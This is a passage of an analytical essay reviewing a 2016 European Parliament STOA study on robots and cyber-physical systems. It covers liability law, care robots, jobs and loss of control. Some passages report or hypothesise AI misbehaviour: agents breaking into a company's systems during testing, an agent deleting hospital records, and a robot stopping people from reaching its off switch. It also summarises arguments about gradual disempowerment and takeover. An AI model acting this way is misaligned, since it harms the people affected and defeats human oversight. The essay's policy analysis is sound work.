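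Freeways have been more difficult. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. A sober human driver would rarely try to get past a police roadblock, and the simple argument from human error did not account for unfamiliar mistakes like this.

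Waymo's cars also make the liability question easier than it looked in 2016, because the passenger isn't driving and the company runs both the software and the service. Liability is still difficult for privately owned cars in which a person and a computer share the driving, like the Tesla.

Machine diagnosis has advanced further than the healthcare post suggested. According to the post, insights would come from sensors in homes and on bodies, and more independent robots would later suggest treatments. Instead, the advances came first from software that reads images and case notes. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that breast screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested a Microsoft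 system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests step by step. It reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of cases, against 20% for a group of experienced doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books.

Neither system needs a robot, and the second ran on general-purpose AI. Both raise the question of who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, as a surgical robot does. The healthcare paper was therefore right about the legal problem, though it discussed it in relation to different machines.

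Employment is the hardest of the three to judge. The Parliament's staff expected robots to displace farm labourers and drivers. Their November note reported that Uber planned to replace 160,000 drivers with driverless cabs, but Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. The clearest effects so far have been in offices. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

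The expectation that new jobs would replace the old ones has some support. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, which is more than the layoffs it counted. But a graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician, and construction jobs end when the project is finished. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A count of jobs lost and gained would not show these differences in skills, duration and pay, and neither does the farming paper's prediction of an equal number of new roles.

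## What futures did the four scenarios describe, and what worries did they raise?

The scenarios showed imagined people living with the machines from the briefing papers. One covered health and disability, another farming, a third manufacturing and security, and the last energy and security. Of the scan's seven fields, security appeared twice, while transport had no scenario to itself, even though the project's stock example was the driverless car.

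At the second workshop, in February 2016, participants used the stories to identify what might worry people living in such futures. They produced questions, which suited a parliament because a question can be useful even if the event it describes is unlikely. For example, lawmakers can ask whether the law would let insurers punish patients for switching off a robot, even if they doubt that insurers would do so.

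The choice of scenario writers probably influenced the questions the scenarios raised. In March 2015, STOA (2015) announced a talk about soft impacts and the "overall cultural shifts" that new technologies cause. The speaker, Swierstra, later worked on the scenarios. A team with this interest was more likely to ask how machines that work well might change people's habits and ideas than how machines might fail.

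### Patients, animals and workers

The question about insurers came from the health scenario. Suppose a care robot reduces a patient's yearly risk of a serious fall from 10% to 6%, and each fall costs her insurer €10,000. If she leaves the robot off, she costs the insurer an average of €400 more a year. An insurer that adds €400 to her premium is only passing on this cost, and can argue that its other customers would otherwise have to pay it. But a patient with a small pension may be unable to afford to turn the robot off, while a rich one could easily pay the charge.

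The healthcare paper raised the problem of a machine that overrules its patient. In this scenario, people may have no real choice even though nobody overrules them. Car insurers already offer a discount to drivers who let a device record how they drive, which means that drivers who refuse in order to protect their privacy pay more.

The most unsettling idea in the farming scenario was an implant that steers animals. Farmers can already buy collars that play a warning sound when a cow approaches an invisible boundary and give her a small shock if she continues. The cow learns this and decides to turn back. An implant that acted directly on her brain could remove that decision, possibly without pain. Someone who judges a farm only by how much its animals suffer might prefer the implant. Anyone who objects to it even if it is painless must think that an animal loses something when it no longer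 directs its own movements.

A farmer could reply that people have controlled livestock for thousands of years with dogs, fences and selective breeding, and that breeding changes an animal's temperament far more thoroughly than an implant would. This is a fair point, but it can also be a reason to object to some kinds of breeding.

The scenario also raises doubts about whether better working conditions would draw young people back to agriculture, a possibility Van Woensel and McCormack reported in the farming paper. If sensors monitor the herd and implants move it, young farmers will work mostly on a screen, and some of the people who would enjoy farming most may not want that job.

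Participants also considered taxes on work done by robots. European states raise much of their revenue from wages, so they lose income when a machine replaces a worker. Take a worker who costs her employer €50,000 a year, of which €20,000 goes to the state in taxes and social contributions. If a robot can do her job for €45,000, the firm saves €5,000 by replacing her, while the state loses up to €20,000, though it may recover part of this by taxing the firm's higher profits. Without the taxes and contributions, she would have cost €30,000 and the firm would have kept her.

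A robot tax would remove this incentive, but the state loses little if the worker finds another job and pays tax there. The tax would also discourage investment in machines that make everyone richer. Lawmakers would have to define a robot, which Delvaux had found very difficult. A tax on machines with bodies would not cover an office program that replaces a clerk.

Van Woensel and Joseph later credited the study with inspiring public debate about a tax on the value robots add, to compensate for lost jobs. How much the study contributed is hard to establish because the idea had other supporters, including Bill Gates, who backed a robot tax in a February 2017 interview.

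### Energy and two kinds of security

The last scenario combined two subjects that the parliamentary staff's August post on energy had treated separately. Energy officials usually use "security" to mean a reliable electricity supply, while police officers and computer specialists use it to mean protection against people who intend harm. These aims can conflict in a smart grid.

Suppose a grid operator can turn down the heating in 100,000 homes for ten minutes whenever the wind drops. This makes a power cut less likely and saves the cost of a reserve power station. But an intruder who takes over the operator's system can switch all 100,000 heaters on or off together, which might cause a power cut. The operator could reduce this danger by watching the network and its users more closely, but then the households would have less privacy.

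The scenario discussions also touched on self-modifying systems and how far people should delegate decisions to machines. Both issues bear directly on loss of control.

### Robots that seem to feel

Another question was how people should treat a robot that appears to have feelings. Simple examples were already on sale, such as Paro, a therapeutic robot that looks like a baby seal and reacts when stroked. According to Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, robotic pets have been the most common robots in nursing homes for about 15 years, and animal companions can ease isolation and reduce stress.

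Almost nobody thinks that Paro, a robot seal, feels anything, so the main objection to it is deception. A resident with dementia may believe the seal is alive and loves her. Some people find this degrading even if it makes her happy. Others answer that her comfort is real and that correcting her would not improve her life.

People might no longer be sure that a more advanced machine's feelings were fake. They could be cruel to it if they wrongly treated it as an object, or they would limit what owners could do with their property for no one's benefit if they wrongly protected it. The machine's behaviour could not settle the question, since engineers can build a robot that whimpers whether or not it feels pain.

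Manufacturers would have their own reasons to build a robot that looks sad when a patient reaches for the off button. The patient may hesitate to switch it off, and if she leaves it on, her insurer would not need to raise her premium.

### "Unsurprising" and "thought-provoking" outcomes

The study divided the scenarios' outcomes into "unsurprising" and "thought-provoking". Privacy and jobs were in the first group. They had come up in almost every briefing paper, and people already share a rough idea of what it means to lose either, though they may disagree about how much privacy to give up for a safer home.

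The thought-provoking outcomes were those in which technology unsettles the meaning of words people use to make such judgements. The study's examples were "human", "body", "disabled", "nature" and "security".

Medicine had already faced a change of this kind. Doctors used to treat a person as dead when breathing and heartbeat had stopped for good. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently ceased to work, and doctors had to decide whether such a patient was alive. Better measurements could not settle the question, because people could agree on the state of the heart and brain and still disagree about whether to call the patient alive. The answer determined when doctors could stop treatment or remove organs for transplant.

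STOA had examined the word "disabled" most closely. In June 2015 it held a workshop called "Robots: enabling the disabled or disabling the abled?", which *Assistive technologies* (Van Woensel and Garrido-Lestache, 2015) describes. Its chair was Ádám Kósa, a deaf Hungarian MEP who had requested the panel's other pilot project, on assistive technologies. An artificial leg that works as well as a natural one would remove most of what makes an amputee disabled. Technology can also make a person more disabled. STOA (2019) pointed out that a blind person who can use a machine with buttons may be unable to use it once the maker replaces the buttons with a touchscreen.

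The workshop's title also suggests that healthy people could become disabled by comparison with colleagues who use technology to extend their abilities. If most warehouse workers wore powered suits that let them lift 100 kilograms, an employer might regard a healthy worker without one as unfit for the job, though she could lift as much as her parents could. STOA added that all technologies are to some extent assistive, because people with and without impairments use them to extend what they can do. If so, there may be no sharp line between a treatment that restores an ability and an improvement that adds one, though a health insurer that pays only for treatment still has to draw a line somewhere.

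The other words raise similar problems. If a vandal smashes an artificial arm that responds to its owner's brain signals, he has damaged property, but the owner may feel that he has broken her arm. A court would have to decide whether the arm is part of her body. If she replaces more and more of her body, people may start to disagree about what makes her human. On the farm, a cow with a steering implant grazes in a field and may look more natural than one in a shed, but software controls where she walks.

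These disputes are awkward for lawmakers. People disagree about harm and blame when impacts are soft and, as Henshaw and Van Barneveld note in their abstract, about whether such effects are a public or private matter. A widow's fondness for a robot seal, for instance, is probably her own business, but the seals become a public concern if a care home buys 20 of them and dismisses two nurses.

An outcome can be surprising without being important, though. Far more people will worry about their jobs in the next ten years than about the meaning of "nature". Words also change all the time without much trouble, as "computer" did when it went from meaning a person who did calculations to meaning a machine. The thought-provoking outcomes matter most where rights or money depend on a word, as they do with "disabled", and a legal affairs committee can also do something about these cases.

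### How a care robot could lead to less care

The study's fullest example was a robot that takes over the hard work of care. Carers spend much of their day lifting, washing and dressing people, which is tiring and often injures their backs. If a robot did this work, they could spend the time talking to residents, but the study warned that care might instead become less caring.

The promise depends on two assumptions. One is that the carers will keep the time they save. In a hypothetical home with 30 residents and six carers, each working an eight-hour shift, every resident gets 96 minutes of a carer's time per shift, of which 60 go on physical work and 36 on everything else. A robot then does 40 of the 60 minutes of physical work.

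| Carers on the shift | Minutes per resident | Physical work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the robot | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| Six, with the robot | 96 | 20 | 76 |
| Four, with the robot | 64 | 20 | 44 |
| Three, with the robot | 48 | 20 | 28 |

If the home keeps all six carers, they have more than twice as much time to talk with residents. If it reduces the shift to four, it can still advertise more time for conversation, although each resident spends a third less time with another person. With three carers, residents get less conversation and less time with other people. The home has to pay for the robot, and wages are usually its largest expense, so the manager will be under pressure to cut staff.

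The other assumption is that physical work and caring are separate. A carer who washes a resident also talks to her, notices a bruise and finds out that she has stopped eating. The task gives them a reason to be together. Once a machine does the washing, the carer needs another reason to visit, and busy people often put off visits that have no definite purpose. Doing something hard or unpleasant for another person can also show affection and develop it. Many parents become attached to a baby partly through the feeding and the sleepless nights.

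Paid carers could also lose human connection. According to Social Europe's commentary, this connection gives care work its meaning even under great stress, and losing it would add to burnout. Some carers would then leave, which would strengthen the home's case for buying more robots.

The study's warning is strongest for tasks such as washing, dressing and feeding, where the carer is close to the resident and has time to talk. It is weaker for lifting, because a carer with an injured back is less able to keep residents company, and using a hoist already leaves little room for conversation. Some residents may also prefer a machine to a stranger when they need help using the toilet.

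Few homes have been able to test it. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) reports in *Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in the care sector* that robots are still not widespread in care. Experts told the office that developers had paid too little attention to what people in need of care want. TAB also calls good care "unimaginable" without interaction between humans, and wants developers to examine how robots affect that interaction. The robot pets in nursing homes are weak evidence either way, because they do none of the hard work of care.

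### Easier and cheaper

According to the study, such examples reflect two simple ways technology changes behaviour: people do more of what becomes easier and use more of what becomes cheaper.

The rule about ease fits the care example because the robot makes it easier both to care for someone and to leave that care to a machine. A son who used to drive an hour to check on his mother can now look at her through the robot's camera. He will probably check on her more often and visit less. Whether this counts as more care or less depends on what people mean by caring, which could change as they get used to the camera.

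Lower prices can also undo a technical improvement. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. The forecast for driverless lorries depends on the same effect. If each trip produces 20% less pollution but lower prices lead firms to make 50% more trips, total pollution rises by 20%. If firms make only 10% more trips, total pollution falls by 12%.

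The study also remarked that what is smart for one may be "dumb for all". For example, suppose 1,000 households on one local network each own an electric car that needs 14 kilowatt-hours a night, and electricity becomes cheaper at 11 p.m. If each household's software waits until then to start a 7-kilowatt charger, the chargers together draw 7 megawatts for two hours and may overload the network. Spread evenly over eight hours, the same charging would need only 1.75 megawatts. Testing one program alone would not reveal the problem, because each program does what its owner wants.

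## Which laws did the study say might need changing?

The workshops had raised questions about insurers, implants and robots that seem to feel, and the Parliament's staff had to work out which questions lawmakers could act on. They picked out those that raised legal issues, matched them with the committees responsible, listed the EU laws that might need review, and separated out the questions that involved several committees.

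The wireless insulin pump from the security paper illustrates why they needed that last task. If a hacker can deliver a fatal dose, lawmakers have to decide how well a manufacturer must protect its devices against intruders. Medical device law is the obvious place for such a rule, but the pump also transmits health data, which concerns the Civil Liberties Committee, and is sold across borders, which concerns the Internal Market Committee. If each committee looked only at its own law, the manufacturer might face several security standards for one pump, or none if every committee left the problem to the others.

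Van Woensel and colleagues recommended the results to eight committees, but not to the one for the environment, public health and food safety, although the briefing covered both health and the environment. That committee still wrote an opinion on Delvaux's draft.

### Seven policy areas

For each of the policy briefing's seven areas, the table gives a typical concern, one or two of the main EU laws in force in 2016, and what has happened to those laws since.

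| Policy area | Typical concern | Main laws in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | May a car without a driver use the road? | Vehicle approval directive (2007), roadworthiness directive (2014) | A 2018 regulation replaced the first; the second is under revision |
| Trade and dual use | Could a foreign buyer turn a civil machine into a weapon? | Dual-use export regulation (2009) | Replaced in 2021 |
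| Data protection | Who may use what a machine records? | General Data Protection Regulation (adopted April 2016) | Applied since May 2018 |
| Safety | How close to people may a robot work? | Machinery directive (2006) | A 2023 regulation is due to take over in January 2027 |
| Health | What tests must a medical robot pass? | Medical devices directive (1993) | A 2017 regulation replaced it |
| Energy and environment | Who disposes of old robots? | Electrical waste directive (2012) | Still in force, with amendments |
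| Several committees at once | Who pays when a machine does harm? | Product Liability Directive (1985) | A new directive applies from 9 December 2026 |

Lawmakers have replaced most of these laws, but several of the revisions were already under way in June 2016. The Commission had proposed new rules for medical devices in 2012 and for vehicle approval in January 2016, a few months after American regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. It was therefore clear without the study that those laws might change. Product liability is a better test of the study's foresight, because the Commission did not propose a new directive for another six years.

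Dual-use goods are civil products that also have military uses. Delvaux's working group had excluded robots used as weapons, but export law still covered part of that subject, because a drone that inspects crops can also look for soldiers. Exporters already needed permission to sell listed dual-use goods outside the Union. Regulation 2021/821 kept this system and added controls on surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression or serious human rights abuses, even if the item is not on the list. The new controls address the risks the study raised about machines that watch people better than those it raised about armed drones.

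Vehicle approval was a more basic obstacle for driverless cars. Before a manufacturer may sell a new model in the Union, a national authority must certify that it meets the technical rules, and in 2016 those rules were written for vehicles with a driver. A 2019 regulation on vehicle safety added requirements for automated vehicles. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *European Commission sets out legislative roadmap*, the Commission's proposal included systems to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, an accident data recorder, and a common data format so that lorries of different makes could travel in close convoy. In 2022 the Commission issued technical rules for vehicles with no driver, though at first only for small production runs.

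The rules are still changing. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler technical requirements and tests for motor vehicles, accompanied by its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The roadworthiness directive on periodic inspections has been under revision since April 2025, according to *Roadworthiness of vehicles* (2025), a position paper from the road safety group ETSC. Inspections matter more when a car drives itself, because an inspector who checks only brakes and tyres would miss a misaligned camera.

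### From a crash to a statute

The project's stock example is a child travelling alone to school in a driverless car. In one possible accident, the car fails to recognise a parked lorry in low sun and hits it, and the child breaks her leg. The manufacturer had updated the car's software the night before.

Her family would probably get money from the car's insurer first, because EU law already required motor insurance to cover injured passengers. With no careless driver to pursue, the insurer would then try to recover the money by claiming against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The European Parliament cited both this directive and the STOA study at the start of its robotics resolution.

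Under the 1985 directive, a victim has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. These rules work well for a snapped brake cable, which an engineer can examine, but less well for a car whose software changes after the sale and whose records belong to the manufacturer.

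The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the basic principle but changes most of the points on which the child's case could fail.

| Problem in the child's case | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not count as a product | Unclear, unless it came inside a physical product | Software is a product, though free and open-source software from outside commerce is exempt |
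| The update created the defect after the sale | The manufacturer could use this as a defence | No such defence while the manufacturer controls the updates |
| The car learned a dangerous habit after the sale | No specific rule | The court must consider the effect of continued learning |
| Only the manufacturer has the records | National rules decided what the family could see | A court can order disclosure, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses |

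Even with all the records, the family may be unable to explain why the software overlooked a lorry. If proof is excessively difficult and the family shows that what it alleges is likely, the court must presume the defect, its causal link to the injury, or both. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

A court also presumes a defect if the car doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A manufacturer that leaves out a required braking system therefore risks losing a damages case as well as its approval. The law firm Hogan Lovells says that recent safety regulations were already demanding for carmakers and that the new directive makes them more so.

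If the defect was in a supplier's camera software, the family could claim the full sum from either company. The carmaker could normally recover money from the supplier afterwards, unless the supplier was a small software firm and the carmaker had agreed in their contract not to do so.

Manufacturers still have one strong defence: they are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at the time of sale or while they still controlled the product. This could matter a great deal for machine learning, since engineers often cannot predict which scenes will cause a system to make errors. A judge might respond that low sun on a road is foreseeable. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product, so a manufacturer could be liable for a crash in one country but not for the same crash in another.

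Compensating victims also doesn't settle whether anybody should be punished. Prosecutors can charge a reckless driver, but when a driverless car crashes, the obvious suspect is a company. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, note that several countries, including Germany, still reject criminal liability for corporations because they base criminal law on individual guilt. Delvaux's group was working on civil law, so this question was largely outside its task.

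The new directive applies from 9 December 2026. Its original wording covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", and the old directive covered earlier ones, so neither covered a car first sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

Member states had until the same December day to pass their own laws, and Germany acted fairly late. Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the German parliament had scheduled the vote for 8 October 2026. The governing coalition announced that week in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the law had passed.

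### The AI liability proposal

In a report accompanying its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission looked for gaps in the safety and liability rules for AI, connected devices and robotics. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, the new product liability law and the AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue under ordinary national rules, where they usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did.

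The Commission withdrew this second proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make European firms more competitive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in the Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was already a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

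The two sides disagree partly about how much product liability covers. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes the hospital's records. The hospital cannot claim under the new directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The developer could also argue that it had not yet put the agent on the market or into service. The hospital would therefore have to rely on national law and, in many cases, prove fault, which the withdrawn proposal might have helped it do.

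Such cases are now plausible. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when systems do harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Kokalari is right that the Union has many rules for AI, but requiring a company to behave safely does not by itself compensate anyone when the company fails to do so.

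### A definition, a risk strategy and a code

The study also recommended a legal definition of smart autonomous robots, a strategy for analysing risks across sectors, and a non-binding code of conduct.

A definition would tell manufacturers and courts which machines a new law covered, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to design machines that fell just outside it. A narrow definition would omit a surgical robot that a surgeon steers by hand, even though the robot can injure a patient, while a broad one might include a washing machine. The European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a second study for the Legal Affairs Committee, discussed the limits of such a definition. The Parliament asked for common definitions in its resolution, and the Commission then planned to decide whether they were "truly necessary", according to the National Law Review.

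Product liability law turned out not to need a separate category for smart robots, and the 2024 directive has none. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider whether a product can keep learning, so the same rules cover a care robot, a car and a program with no body. This was probably the better solution, because it makes no difference to an injured child's family whether the machine was smart.

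The proposed risk strategy addressed a weakness in how the Union regulates products. Suppose the same navigation software runs in delivery drones, tractors and hospital trolleys. Three sets of specialists might each find the risk acceptable in their own sector, without anyone considering what would happen if one faulty update stopped all the machines at once. Someone would have to add up the risks across sectors, which is difficult because a farm inspector and a hospital regulator use different tests and may not know they are dealing with the same software.

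A code of conduct is quicker to write and easier to change than a directive. It can also cover conduct that is hard to define in law, such as whether an engineer should make a robot look sad when its owner tries to switch it off. But the engineers most likely to follow a voluntary code are those who need it least. A code becomes more useful if employers write it into contracts or judges use it to decide what counts as careful work. The Parliament attached a code for robotics engineers to its 2017 resolution as part of a proposed charter.

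### Concerns beyond the law

The study ended its legal work with a list of concerns that it described as outside the reach of law. One was the control of cyborgs, people with machines built into their bodies.

Many of the soft impacts in the scenarios are also hard to legislate for. Inspectors can check that a care home has the number of staff the law requires, but no law can make a carer fond of a resident. Parliament could ban steering implants for cows, but a ban would not settle whether an animal with an implant is still part of nature. A son who watches his mother through a robot's camera and visits less often has broken no rule, and few people would want a rule that made him visit.

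Law can still influence such matters indirectly. If public insurance pays for an hour of a carer's company as well as for a robot, fewer homes will replace carers with robots. Describing a concern as beyond the law's reach could therefore give members an excuse to ignore it when they might have addressed it through funding, professional training or public procurement.

The study also acknowledged that law is a fragile form of protection or precaution, even for the concerns it can address. Product liability is an example. The Commission proposed the new directive six years after the study, the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and it takes effect more than ten years after the study appeared. It also doesn't cover products sold before it takes effect. A car first sold on 8 December 2026 stays under the old directive of 1985, and a victim generally has ten years from that sale to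 bring a claim. Someone injured by that car in 2035 will therefore have to rely on the 1985 rules, unless a court treats a later software update as a new product.

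## How near did the study come to highly autonomous AI and loss of control?

Product law deals with machines that injure people while somebody is still in charge, but a few passages in the study raise doubts about whether people would stay in charge.

"Control" has several meanings in these passages. A patient controls a device, such as a care robot, if she can switch it off. An authority controls a product, such as a car, if it can keep unsafe models off the market. A society controls its own habits if it could still decide to look after its old people without robots. Humanity controls AI as long as somebody can direct, correct or stop it. People can lose one kind of control and keep the others. For example, if the care robot's off switch fails, the patient loses control of it, but the authority can still order a recall.

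The table runs from the mildest passage to the most far-reaching.

| Passage | Whose control is at stake | How far the study goes |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot overrides its patient | A user's, over a device | Explores it in the health scenario |
| A product's algorithms modify themselves | A regulator's, over a product | Names it |
| Robots act without ethical limits | A commander's over a device, and a regulator's over its rules | Names it |
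| People delegate too much to machines | Society's, over its habits | Analyses it, mainly through care |
| Robots have feelings or rights | An owner's, over a device | Raises it as a question about how to treat robots |
| "Super smart, quick, strong cyborgs" | Society's, over enhanced people, and perhaps humanity's | Names it in a list |

### Patients, products and soldiers

When a robot overrides its patient, she loses control, but mostly to other people. If it makes her take her pills, it carries out the wishes of her doctor, her insurer or its manufacturer. Any of them could change its instructions, and a court could order them to. The passage is about whose wishes should prevail. The health scenario develops this question by adding an insurer who makes the off switch expensive to use.

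The passage on self-modifying products is closer to present concerns about AI. The worry is that their algorithms could "evolve in an undesirable way". Suppose a hospital buys a robot trolley that learns from experience to deliver meals faster. It learns that people step aside if it doesn't slow down, so after six months it passes patients at a speed that safety inspectors never observed. Nothing in it is broken, and nobody has hacked it or told it to frighten anyone. If 200 hospitals own the same model, their trolleys may soon all behave differently under the same safety certificate.

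A regulator could require manufacturers to stop the learning at the point of sale, or to retest the trolleys every few months. The study identifies the problem but does not work through a case like this. Kritikos, one of its editors, later treated it as a problem of AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Kritikos (2019) wrote that existing law was struggling with machines that teach themselves and are increasingly hard to understand, and linked this to concerns about "control and responsibility".

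In their August post on security, Van Woensel and McCormack ask whether people are safe near machines that have no moral code. Their examples are drones that collect personal data and military robots that mistake civilians for opponents. Neither fits the question very well. The drone is probably doing what its operator wants. The military robot has misidentified someone, which a moral code would not prevent. A machine with a perfect rule against shooting civilians would still shoot a farmer if it mistook his spade for a rifle. The rule would help only if the machine recognised the farmer as a civilian and would have fired without the rule.

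The post also raises the possibility of governments prescribing a particular code by law, but doesn't specify what it should contain. The Legal Affairs Committee was unlikely to take this up, since Delvaux had excluded weapons from her group's work.

By November, the staff members Van Woensel and McCormack had written that "the ability to control CPS needs to be studied." They thought people would control such machines by predicting their movements and behaviour. This works in a factory, where a worker who knows that a robot arm is about to swing left can keep to the right. But prediction is not the same as control. A driver can stop a car whose next turn she can't predict, as long as the brakes work. With a highly autonomous AI, being able to stop the system matters more than predicting what it will do, because engineers could correctly predict that it would ignore their commands and still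 be unable to control it.

### Delegation

By 2016, people had already delegated a good deal to machines. In its policy briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service noted that ordinary cars could decide when to turn on the lights, when to brake and when the driver should rest. It added that machines were starting to interact with one another as well as with people.

The study warned that such delegation could take things out of people's control. For a single driver this can happen quite quickly. Someone who has let software drive for ten years may trust it too much, as Van Woensel and Kelly feared. She may also be too out of practice to drive when the software suddenly returns control, even though she still has the legal right and the physical means to take over.

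A whole society can lose control in a similar way. In the study's care example, this could happen because people tend to choose whatever is easier and cheaper. Each care home that replaces a carer with a robot makes a reasonable decision about its own budget, but together these decisions may leave old people with less human company, an outcome nobody chose.

At first the change is easy to reverse, because a home can hire its carers back. After 20 years it may be much harder, because few young people will have trained for the work, the experienced carers will have retired, and the building may have no room for more staff. Families could then vote for human care and still not get it for a decade. The study's example does not go this far, but it describes a move in this direction.

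### Robots with rights, and cyborgs

A robot with feelings or rights would raise a different difficulty, because people might be able to stop it but not be allowed to. If a court decided that a robot had an interest in continuing to run, its owner might need a good reason to switch it off, as a farmer in many countries needs one to kill a dog. This would matter much more for an AI system that ran a port or a bank than for one household robot, since a legal bar on switching the system off could be as effective as a technical one. The study treated robots' feelings as a question about how people should behave towards machines, and didn't connect them with control.

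The main report comes nearest to superhuman ability in its item about the "control of super smart, quick, strong cyborgs". These cyborgs would be better than people at thinking, reacting and lifting, while the other machines in the study may do better than people at one job, such as steering a lorry or cutting tissue.

But a cyborg is still a person, so the item is as much about enhanced humans as technology. However clever her implants, she has to sleep, probably has friends and a family, and can go to prison. There is also only one of her, whereas the owner of an AI program can make 10,000 copies of it overnight. The obvious fear is that a small group of enhanced people would dominate everyone else. That would be serious, but societies have long experience with small groups that have too much power.

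It is therefore strange that the study put cyborgs among the concerns beyond the reach of law. Criminal law already applies to them, more clearly than to an autonomous program, which cannot be arrested. Regulators could also refuse to approve the implants. Perhaps the editors meant only that cyborgs were too remote a prospect to legislate for. Or they may have meant that police could not enforce the law against someone far smarter, quicker and stronger than themselves. That second meaning comes close to the problem of controlling a superhuman AI, because a rule is of little use if nobody can enforce it. The list entry is too short to show which they meant. Either way, no committee had to deal with the item because it was on that list.

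### What the main report does not discuss

The main report does not discuss AI that surpasses human ability in general. Each machine it covers does a particular job, and an expert in that job can usually tell whether the machine is doing it badly. A surgeon, for example, can check a surgical robot's work. Nobody could check an AI in this way if it were better than every expert in every field.

The study does not discuss self-improvement either, in the sense of an AI helping to build a more capable AI that is then better at building the next one, although the passage on self-modifying algorithms may suggest otherwise. The hospital trolley gets better at delivering meals, but not at designing trolleys. A regulator could keep up with the trolley by testing it twice a year, but perhaps not with a process in which each round sped up the next.

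The study also doesn't consider that a machine might resist being switched off. In the health scenario, the pressure to leave the robot on comes from an insurer. A machine could exert such pressure itself without hating anyone or fearing death. A robot instructed never to leave a patient unattended would follow that instruction more reliably if it stopped people from reaching the switch. Its designers would have to foresee and prevent this.

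The main report does not discuss global catastrophe or human extinction. The policy briefing mentions disaster, but as something the Parliament might later have to react to, which implies that the Parliament would still exist. The staff's posts on security and transport don't cover any of these subjects.

It is fair to conclude that the study missed the subject, because none of the six passages describes how people in general might lose control of an AI system. These ideas were available at the time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known accounts of how an AI might take over, had come out in 2014, and Delvaux's draft, dated 31 May 2016, raised the possibility that AI might surpass people. What the study was about and how its staff carried it out both help to explain the gap, but a member who relied on the study alone would not have learned that some researchers thought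 AI might threaten human survival.

### A slower way to lose control

A more generous reading of the study starts with the care home. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A company needs workers, as well as customers who have earned money to spend. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will no longer depend on people, and voting and shopping may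 not be enough to protect human interests.

In a mild outcome, people would live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In a severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. The researchers compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

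In both the care example and this argument, the machines work as intended and nobody plans the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to turn to AI for affection and patience, because these are scarce among humans and AI can supply them without limit. Participants in the STOA workshops had considered something similar when they discussed robots that seem to feel.

The study, however, said that people delegate because of ease and price, and people who delegate for those reasons can stop if they dislike the result. Kulveit and colleagues add competition, which may prevent them from stopping. Suppose a care home with six carers charges €4,000 a month, and one that relies on robots charges €3,000. Some families will pay extra for human company. But if too many choose the cheaper home, the one with carers closes, and the families who wanted to pay extra lose that choice.

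A law on minimum staffing would solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can count on such laws, because companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profits influencing politicians and public opinion. The STOA scenarios, by contrast, treated care, farming, manufacturing and energy largely separately, and the staff who worked back from them to present law assumed that the Parliament would remain able to act.

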